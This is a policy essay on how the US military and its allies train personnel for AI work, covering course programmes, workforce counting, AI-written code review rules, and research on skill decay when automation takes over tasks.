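The Pentagon recognised years ago that different jobs need different AI training. In the fiscal 2020 defence act, Congress ordered it to write a strategy for teaching service members about AI, including a curriculum that would give them a basic knowledge of the subject. The Department of Defense's *DoD AI Education Strategy* (2020), which came from its Joint AI Center, sorted people into six categories:

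- Lead AI: senior leaders who set policy and priorities
- Drive AI: officials who make sure that the right tools get developed and delivered
- Create AI: the engineers and scientists who build the tools
- Embed AI: technical staff who help put the tools into service
- Facilitate AI: people who represent users' needs to the developers
- Employ AI: the users themselves

This was a sensible start, because an engineer needs to learn how to build a neural network while a drone operator does not. But the categories are mostly based on producing and using AI. Lawyers and testers, who have to judge tools they neither build nor use, have no category of their own.

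The strategy remained in place after the Pentagon merged the organisation responsible for it, the Joint AI Center, into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. The Pentagon has also defined more detailed AI "work roles", including a risk and ethics specialist and a test and evaluation specialist, which fill part of the gap.

The AI office now seems to put delivery ahead of education. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said that its move under Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had got it "laser-focused on delivering capability to the warfighter", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gave the office seven priority projects, none of which is mainly about education. The nearest is GenAI.mil, a platform of chatbots and other generative AI tools, which comes with free training.

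### An AI workforce that nobody has counted

Work roles only help if somebody knows who fills them, and GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce. The Pentagon had written the roles but had not assigned responsibility or set a timetable for the remaining steps, which included labelling the roles in personnel databases and creating a qualification programme.

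GAO made three recommendations. In August 2024 the Pentagon replied that it planned to label the AI roles by September 2026 and finish identifying the workforce by the end of March 2027, but that it would need more money. A year later it had sent GAO no update, and all three recommendations were still open. It had made the most progress on the third, which was to make its personnel plans consistent, but those plans still used different terms, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", for overlapping groups of people.

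GAO's suggestion in October 2026 that Congress step in implies that the job was still not done.

Nobody can judge whether there are enough training courses without knowing how many people need them. If 500 testers pass a course on AI, that might be most of the testers who work on AI or one in twenty. The Pentagon also can't easily find the people who most need training, such as an engineer who became responsible for a classifier halfway through a project without a change in job title.

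### The mapping agency's two courses

The course closest to the exercises above is GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) launched in spring 2024. GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence. The NGA analyses satellite pictures and manages the development of Maven's image-recognition models. The course has one version for developers and another for users.

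Anna Rubinstein, then the agency's chief of responsible AI, described the course in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*. The lessons follow a tool's development from requirements through data, models and systems to deployment. At the end, students join an imaginary red team, a group that looks for weaknesses, and colleagues bring them a model that is causing concern. They work on the problem for three rounds, each with a plot twist. A student who blamed the data in the first round may find in the second that the camera was the problem. This is good practice because the evidence about a fault in a real tool rarely arrives all at once.

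People who take the course also sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly, according to NGA. The pledge may remind them that they are personally responsible, but an employer learns more from watching how someone handles the three rounds.

When the course began, only staff in the agency's data and digital innovation directorate had to take it. Rubinstein planned to give priority to the people who worked most directly with AI, whether they produced it or used it. Her director, Mark Munsell, wanted a formal certification, and the agency hoped to accredit other organisations to run their own versions. NGA does not seem to have published how long the course is or how many people have passed it.

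Munsell also mentioned that the agency teaches an older skill, working out a precise coordinate from an image. Staff must qualify before doing this because a precision-guided weapon may fly to the coordinate they produce. Reviewing a classifier's alert can have the same result, so there is a good case for requiring a qualification for that too.

Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*, reports that the agency has since required every new recruit to demonstrate ability in AI and data management, and that the rule also covers current employees. The agency is giving those employees new training, according to Novelly (2026), in *Want to join NGA?*. But a recruit could be skilled at getting answers from AI without knowing how to tell when they are wrong, so whether the rule promotes responsible use depends largely on what the agency asks recruits to demonstrate.

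### The Marines' 45 minutes and the Army's specialists

The Marine Corps has the broadest requirement. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates 'Basic AI' training course for all troops* (2026) reports that all Marines, including reservists, must take a Basic AI Course by the end of 2026, and that new Marines must finish it within a year of their entry-level training. The online course takes about 45 minutes and covers key concepts and uses, such as how AI can support decisions. Officials wrote that it "emphasizes awareness rather than technical expertise". They expected to add intermediate and advanced courses in the next fiscal year.

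Training roughly 200,000 Marines for 45 minutes each takes 150,000 hours, enough to put 3,750 people through a 40-hour course. The short course is still worthwhile, because any Marine may use a chatbot and should know that it can invent a regulation. But 45 minutes is too short to learn how to recognise when a classifier is operating outside the conditions it was tested in, let alone how to set up a trial of one. The course is also optional for the Corps' civilian employees, and civilians do much of the American military's buying and testing of equipment.

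The Army's AI 201 course goes further into everyday use. *AI education enhances workforce productivity*, published by the military's media service, DVIDS, describes seven skill areas. One is delegation, in which soldiers ask which parts of a task AI can handle, which parts people should do without it, and where AI belongs in the process, if anywhere. A designer faces a similar question when deciding which steps of a kill chain to automate. The course encourages use as well as caution, teaching soldiers that they "must develop the habit of using AI regularly".

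In December 2025, the Army announced a new officer specialty in AI, known as 49B. Its officers are to receive graduate-level training and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining the Army's AI systems. Officers could apply to transfer into the specialty from January 2026. Officers with this training could help reviewers question suppliers' claims, especially if some were assigned to test units and contracting offices as well as development teams.

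The Army is also creating a job for robotics technicians, coded 390A. According to Soldier Systems, some of the first will join the experimental units that try out autonomous weapons and vehicles, while earlier specialists served only in special operations. A technician serving in a drone unit may be the first to notice that the drones' new cameras differ from the ones used in testing.

The Naval Academy, which educates about 4,400 future officers at a time, is setting up a school for computing, cybersecurity, AI and robotics. It will combine four existing departments by summer 2027, including computer science and the department that teaches weapons, robotics and control engineering. The academy wants its graduates to be able to lead units that mix people and machines, and to "operate ethically". Merging departments does not by itself teach ethics or testing, but it might make joint projects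 easier. For example, computer science students could design a robot's stop control and weapons students could try to defeat it.

### Thirty users for every trainee

AI use has grown much faster than any of these programmes. Michael said in June 2026 that the Pentagon had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, and 1.5 million six months later. He also said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

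The user figures probably overstate how much people rely on the platform. Michael spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day", but later that month the Pentagon's AI website stated only that more than 1.6 million had used GenAI.mil, which could include people who tried it once. The figure rose to 1.7 million by the end of August, according to Fortune (2026).

The training figure may understate how many people have had some instruction, since it leaves out those who took a course run by their own service. But it counts everyone who signed up, and some of them were presumably still waiting for training in June. Even if five times as many people had received some training, most users would have had none.

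The waiting list suggests that staff want to learn. But in his letter introducing the platform, Hegseth had told all staff to learn the tool and make it part of their work "immediately", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. DefenseScoop reports that some users and outside experts were concerned about an apparent lack of rigorous training and evaluation before that order.

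Michael responds to such concerns by saying that the platform has guardrails and clear policies, and that these users are ordinary employees, not troops in a war. He compared the rules to those for a web browser, which is reasonable for someone who wants help with a job description, one of his examples. His other example was a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Congress relies on such reports to oversee the Pentagon, including its use of autonomous weapons, so it matters if an AI draft leaves out a waiver or invents a test result. Somebody needs to spend a good part of those five hours comparing the draft with the original documents.

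One Pentagon official said that his team had called an AI-written report to Congress its best in five years. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, is more doubtful about the quality of the work. The Pentagon could have experts check a sample of AI-assisted and ordinary reports without knowing which are which, since neither an author's opinion nor the number of users can show how good the reports are. It could then teach the mistakes they find in its courses.

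The Pentagon's free sessions, by contrast, are "designed to build confidence in using AI", according to its launch announcement. Some staff do need encouragement. Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, told a conference that some Marines jump straight in while others are very hesitant, according to MeriTalk. But those who jump in may already be too confident. A course for both groups would have to teach them when to trust the tool, which is harder to teach than how to use it.

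### When users start building tools

People learning to use a tool responsibly mostly learn to check its output and to recognise tasks it should not be used for. People learning to design one responsibly learn to decide in advance what the tool may do, what happens when its output is uncertain, and how anyone would find out that it had failed. A designer's mistake affects everyone who uses the tool, whereas a careful user protects only one piece of work at a time.

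| Training | Who it is for | What it mainly teaches |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil sessions | All Pentagon staff | Using the platform's tools |
| Basic AI Course | Marines | General awareness |
| AI 201 | Soldiers | Using AI, including when not to |
| GREAT, user version | NGA staff who use AI | Judging risk when using a tool |
| GREAT, developer version | NGA staff who build AI | Responsible design, from requirements to deployment |
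| 49B specialty | Selected Army officers | Building, deploying and maintaining AI systems |

GenAI.mil has blurred this distinction. By June 2026 the department had created more than 100,000 AI agents customised for particular tasks, and many of the people who built them are probably not engineers.

Suppose a logistics sergeant builds an agent that reads maintenance reports every morning and lists the vehicles that are fit to drive. The sergeant has to decide whether a lorry with no report counts as fit, whether the agent shows its sources, and who checks the list. These are design decisions, even if they take only ten minutes and require no code. If the agent counts a lorry with no report as fit, a convoy may set out with a lorry whose brakes nobody has inspected. A course on writing better prompts would not have prepared the sergeant to make these decisions.

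Sending the makers of 100,000 agents on a developer's course would be impractical. Instead, the platform could ask people to answer a few questions before sharing an agent, such as what it does when information is missing, and to show the result of one test in which it should refuse. People who make agents only for their own use could skip this. An agent that feeds into intelligence, targeting or safety should go to a trained developer.

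### What the White House and Congress have ordered

In NSPM-11, President Trump gave the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary 120 days to "develop and implement" an AI for National Security Curriculum. The curriculum is meant to teach relevant staff to follow the applicable guidance when using AI systems and to keep them current on what the most advanced AI can and cannot do.

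Both aims are mainly about using AI. The White House addresses design elsewhere in the memorandum by telling agencies to hire more technical staff, do research on reliable and controllable AI, and start building a reserve of outside experts. A curriculum for "relevant personnel" could still cover designers, testers and buyers, but the memorandum does not require it to.

The curriculum was also due only 30 days after the revised Directive 3000.09, which is still not public. Instructors who have to teach the "applicable guidance" on autonomous weapons can use the 2023 text, but they may soon need to rewrite their lessons.

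Two months after the curriculum's deadline, Rebecca Morgan, who runs the academy of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said it was creating some "very basic" but compulsory AI training (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). It is unclear whether this training is part of the White House's curriculum. The agencies may also have finished a curriculum without releasing it.

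Congress set its own requirements in the fiscal 2026 defence act. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) lists several that bear on training:

- a policy on the security and governance of AI across the department, which must cover workforce training
- AI topics in cybersecurity training
- a Navy pilot programme that uses generative AI and spatial computing, such as virtual reality, to train people and assess their skills

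The Navy's programme uses AI to teach but doesn't teach people about AI. The first two provisions are mostly about security, such as protecting a model from an enemy who tampers with its data. Developers and testers need that knowledge, but a secure classifier can still mistake buses for launchers.

WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* puts the deadline for the department-wide policy at 180 days after the act became law, which was mid-June 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, but on 17 November Mark Gorak, a Pentagon official responsible for the cyber workforce, announced that AI would become "a fundamental requirement in training" for all cybersecurity roles. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reports that the workforce has 79 such roles and about 240,000 people, and is short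 by 24,000.

Gorak also described a hiring method that would suit AI training well. Candidates for cyber jobs will have to do the job's tasks on a practice network under a time limit, using AI if they want, and their degrees and years of experience will count for less. The Pentagon could assess testers and analysts of AI the same way. The act also orders a task force to set up isolated computer environments for experimenting with AI, where trainees could break a classifier without harming anybody.

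### Britain and NATO

Britain builds training into its principles more directly than the United States does. One of the five principles in its 2022 policy on military AI is "understanding", which requires people who work with an AI system to understand it and its outputs well enough for their role. The Responsible AI Senior Officers whom JSP 936 requires can ask whether a project meets that standard. The American principle of traceability includes a similar requirement but combines it with rules on documentation and auditing.

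However, British defence may not have enough instructors to put the principle into practice. The House of Commons Defence Committee warned in January 2025 that it was short of AI skills. The British approach also leaves each organisation to judge what understanding a role needs. An exercise with a pass mark would give senior officers a clearer standard to check against.

NATO has a harder problem because its members train their own forces. In 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational command, where officers from many countries work together. Some may have spent weeks learning how image recognition fails, while others may have had a single briefing. The certification standard that NATO's review board has worked on would not reveal this difference, because it applies to AI tools rather than their users' training.

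NATO already has a common standard for the minimum qualifications of forward air controllers, the soldiers who guide aircraft to their targets, so that a pilot from one country can rely on a controller from another. A similar standard for people who review AI-generated targets could specify the skills they need and how often they must demonstrate them, while letting each country run its own courses.

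## How do people keep their skills when AI does more of the work?

People keep a skill mainly by using it, so an armed force that hands routine work to AI has to give its staff practice in some other way. Studies of pilots, doctors and programmers suggest that skills can fade, or never form, when a machine does the work. The size of the effect differs between studies, and none of them tested people doing military jobs.

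### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong and a person has to take over. Operators who used to control the plant by hand now mostly watch it. They lose their fine timing and forget what they knew about the plant's faults, because people remember best what they use often. But when operators have to take over, the plant is usually behaving strangely, so they need to be more skilled than average even though they are out of practice.

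Skill loss can take years to appear because the first people to supervise an automated plant learned the job by doing it manually. Bainbridge reported a concern that they were relying on skills that later generations would not have. She also doubted that anyone could check the machine's decisions one by one. If a computer does the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than people can, a person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

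Suppose snow makes the launcher classifier useless, and the unit goes back to searching drone video by eye. An analyst who joined three years ago may never have done that. The more reliable the classifier was, the longer the unit will have gone without practice, which is why Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training.

The unit could lose the ability to find launchers unaided, to tell when an alert is wrong, or to design and test the classifier. It can lose one of these skills without losing the others, so each needs to be assessed separately.

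### Doing the task unaided

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. Most could still fly well by hand, though only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows how to steer.

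The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that the computers normally do, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. None of them practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to do it, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, with an average miss of 4,686 feet. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks, so keeping the skill may depend on staying engaged.

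Other studies are less reassuring about flying by hand. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline licence. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their skill better than total experience. This is stronger evidence than a study of 16 volunteers, though pilots who practise more may also differ in other ways.

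Doctors who search video of the bowel for growths do work closer to an analyst's. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if AI caused the fall, it affected experienced doctors within months.

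The study cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI and the patients differed slightly between the two periods. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation or other trends could still explain it.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps of this size more often while they had AI, but after adjustment,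 their detection rate once it was removed was about the same as before they had it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian trial's margin of error is wide enough that experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later examinations, but the study covered only six doctors.

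An armed force should therefore treat skill decay as a risk and measure it, rather than assume it will happen. Drone surveillance also differs from a bowel examination because an enemy may be hiding what the operator is looking for. The closest military case on public record is probably that of the Patriot crews of 2003, whose tracking skills had weakened, but narrow training caused this more than automation did.

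### Judging what the machine produces

There is less evidence on whether people who work with AI get worse at checking it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people were more accurate while AI helped them, but over several weeks they became less accurate on new items given right after that help.

People who use AI may also give up sooner when they work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer. When they later worked alone, those who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent. A reviewer with the same habit might stop looking after the first image that seems to confirm an alert, although findings about fraction problems may not apply to targeting.

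A unit cannot detect skill loss from its ordinary results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people performed better with AI than they later did without it. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute when working alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

Checking a machine's work probably depends partly on being able to do that work. Kahn and colleagues found that the West Point cadets they tested were better than the public at both identifying aircraft and resisting wrong advice. An analyst who can no longer recognise a launcher by eye has little reason beyond general doubt to reject an alert.

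### Can moral judgment decay too?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons could cause "moral deskilling" in armed forces. She treats moral judgment as a skill that people develop by making real choices, so soldiers who leave those choices to machines get less practice. An officer who has accepted a program's estimates of civilian harm for two years may find it hard to explain why one is wrong, or to judge whether the military gain justifies the deaths.

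One reply is that combat is a bad way to learn moral judgment. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that fear, anger and exhaustion lead soldiers to commit abuses that a well-designed machine would not. If Arkin is right, a machine might prevent some crimes, but someone must still decide where to send it. Another reply is that officers can keep practising on past cases and in exercises, which they already do because few of them face many such choices in war. Vallor also accepts that technology can support moral skills. Software that collects the facts could give an officer more time to weigh them.

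Exercises seem the best way to keep these skills, provided that officers have to reach their own view before seeing the software's. But a decline in moral judgment is harder to measure than an altitude error because experienced officers can disagree about whether an attack would be excessive. A force could give officers similar cases every year and have others grade their reasons without knowing who wrote them. It would then at least notice if the reasons became less thorough.

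### Learning to build with AI

Engineers who use AI may never acquire the skills they need to supervise it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

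In a study by Anthropic researchers, people who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code is wrong, probably because people who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Within the AI group, results varied with how people used it.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
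|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so more motivated learners may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks and tested a new skill, so it does not show that experienced engineers forget skills they already have.

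AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores. In another trial, about a thousand school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam than students without AI, but those whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim that AI either improves or harms skills across the whole population. The evidence does give armed forces a reason to set trainees' tools to offer hints, which takes little effort.

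### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

A DoD playbook warns that generative AI turns developers "from creators to reviewers". DoD's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the instruction in force since 8 September, sets the rules for that review.

Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes, and must treat it as "unverified input". It must go through the same or similar review and security tests as code written by hand, including checks for logical errors, subtle bugs and safety problems. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. Teams must also record which models they used.

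These rules are sensible, but much depends on who decides whether a change is safety-critical. A change to how the software rounds coordinates might look as minor as a new colour for the classifier's map, but it could move an alert from a field to the house beside it. The instruction sets no minimum requirement for human approval of changes judged not to be safety-critical.

The instruction also exempts software funded by research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use. That lets researchers experiment, but a team may then inherit thousands of lines of code at once from people who have moved on and kept no record of what AI wrote. War on the Rocks points out that military systems also rely on outside open-source packages whose volunteer developers use AI, and that nobody in the supply chain records which code it wrote.

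### Finding a fault in code that nobody wrote

Suppose the launcher hunter must stop searching if its two hours are up *or* it has left the search area, but an AI model writes code that stops it only if both are true.

| Two hours up? | Outside the area? | Should it stop? | Does the faulty code stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

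The faulty code runs without an error message and would pass a test that covered only the top two rows. If the model also writes the tests, it may repeat its mistake in them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, finds that such tests tend to confirm the code a model has produced rather than expose its faults. The Pentagon's instruction helps because it also requires review of AI-written tests.

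To find the fault, a reviewer has to know the rule from a source other than the code, such as the commander's limits or the legal review. They also have to read the condition closely enough to see what it does, and think of a test in which the time runs out while the munition is still inside the area. They have to know which other parts of the software use the condition's result, because a correct stop command is useless if the steering program doesn't act on it.

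A second AI model can help review code, but it is weakest at catching violations of rules that the code doesn't contain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on such faults, including one that scheduled aircraft maintenance only after two limits had both passed, when either should have been enough. The reviewers reliably caught textbook bugs, but their detection of these faults ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. Writing the rule down in a form that software can test is therefore at least as important as adding another reviewer.

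People and AI together should still catch more than either alone. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged and 64.2% of those that people found only later. The benchmark has equal numbers of each, so humans score 50% by design. Adding the later bugs that the AI found brings the combined score to 82.1%. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody ever found, so the total number that both missed is unknown.

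Careful review takes time. A software lead at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, says teams there reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. If that share applies to lines of code, a team must review 10,000 lines to keep 3,000. At 300 lines an hour, this would take about 33 hours, though reviewers can reject some of the code at a glance.

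The instruction requires training for "appropriate" team members on common weaknesses in AI-written code, on prompts and on intellectual property. The training would be more useful if it also covered debugging, where the programmers who used AI did worst, and included time with the people who use the software.

### Which remedies work?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The finding that recent practice predicts pilots' skill supports this. Simulators alone may not be enough, according to most participants in a survey reported by Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Pilots also avoided flying by hand because they feared monitoring software would flag their mistakes, so analysts need to know that a poor practice session won't count against them.

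Someone also has to switch the AI off for people practising without it, because in early trials of the programming experiment, 25% to 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway. A unit could hide the classifier's alerts from the analysts who are practising while a colleague in another room monitors the alerts. The unit would then miss no more launchers than usual, and the analysts could see afterwards what they had overlooked.

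Planted errors test whether reviewers are checking. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A unit can reduce that risk by telling the analyst immediately after each decision that the error was planted. It must also ensure that no planted alert can reach the targeting staff. Measuring individuals this way is slow. An analyst who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 56% to 94%. At one planted error a shift, it takes about five months to reach 100, which would narrow the range to roughly 71% to 87% if the analyst kept catching the same share.

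Planted errors are probably more useful when people get feedback on each one they miss, since Bainbridge thought people develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, which is a large effect, but we can infer little from it about what would help someone find a hidden launcher.

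Experiments on automation bias suggest that a warning alone does not prevent it. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias reduced errors of commission, such as obeying a wrong instruction, but not errors of omission, such as missing a problem the system failed to flag. Working in pairs did not help, which is a reason to doubt that a second person's approval makes a strike much safer. In a small experiment in 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced a system's failures in training checked its advice more carefully, though still not completely, than people who had only heard that it could fail.

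Rotation between design and field posts has the least direct support. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest rotating pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying so that they get more practice at landing. An engineer who has spent six months with a drone unit would probably spot the missing "or" in the stop rule sooner. But the Patriot crews moved on before they became truly proficient, so analysts should change posts less often than engineers.

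Minimum practice hours and expiring certificates are based on evidence that people forget skills. A 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues found that pilots' mental skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, while their hand-eye skills held up. Current rules let pilots go six months without practice before they lose the right to fly on instruments. The US aviation regulator has repeatedly told airlines to maintain pilots' manual skills, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*.

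Hours are easy to count, but an analyst can log them without learning anything. A certificate is better if it requires a test, and the test must cover the skills that fade. Most of the 747 pilots would have passed a check of basic hand-flying, but it would not have revealed their trouble with navigation. For analysts, a test every six months could include searching raw video and recognising when the classifier is being used outside the conditions it was tested in.

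### What this would cost

Take the 21 reviewers who could give 1,000 targets a day ten minutes each, and suppose that each works 225 eight-hour shifts a year.

| Measure | Hours per reviewer per year | Hours for all 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day each month without AI | 48 | 1,008 |
| One planted error per shift, with five minutes for review and feedback | 19 | 394 |
| A four-hour test every six months | 8 | 168 |
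| Total | 75 | 1,570 |

That is about 4% of their working time, or a little less than one full-time reviewer. Preparing the video, planting the errors and grading the tests might take another full-time post. The unit would therefore need about 23 people instead of 21. Rotation takes more time, because an engineer who spends six months of every three years in the field is away from the design team for a sixth of the time.

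The commander also has to keep practice in searching by eye on the schedule when the unit is busy and most tempted to cancel it. Missing a month probably does little harm, but a unit that keeps cancelling should stop relying on searches by eye as its backup for a classifier failure.
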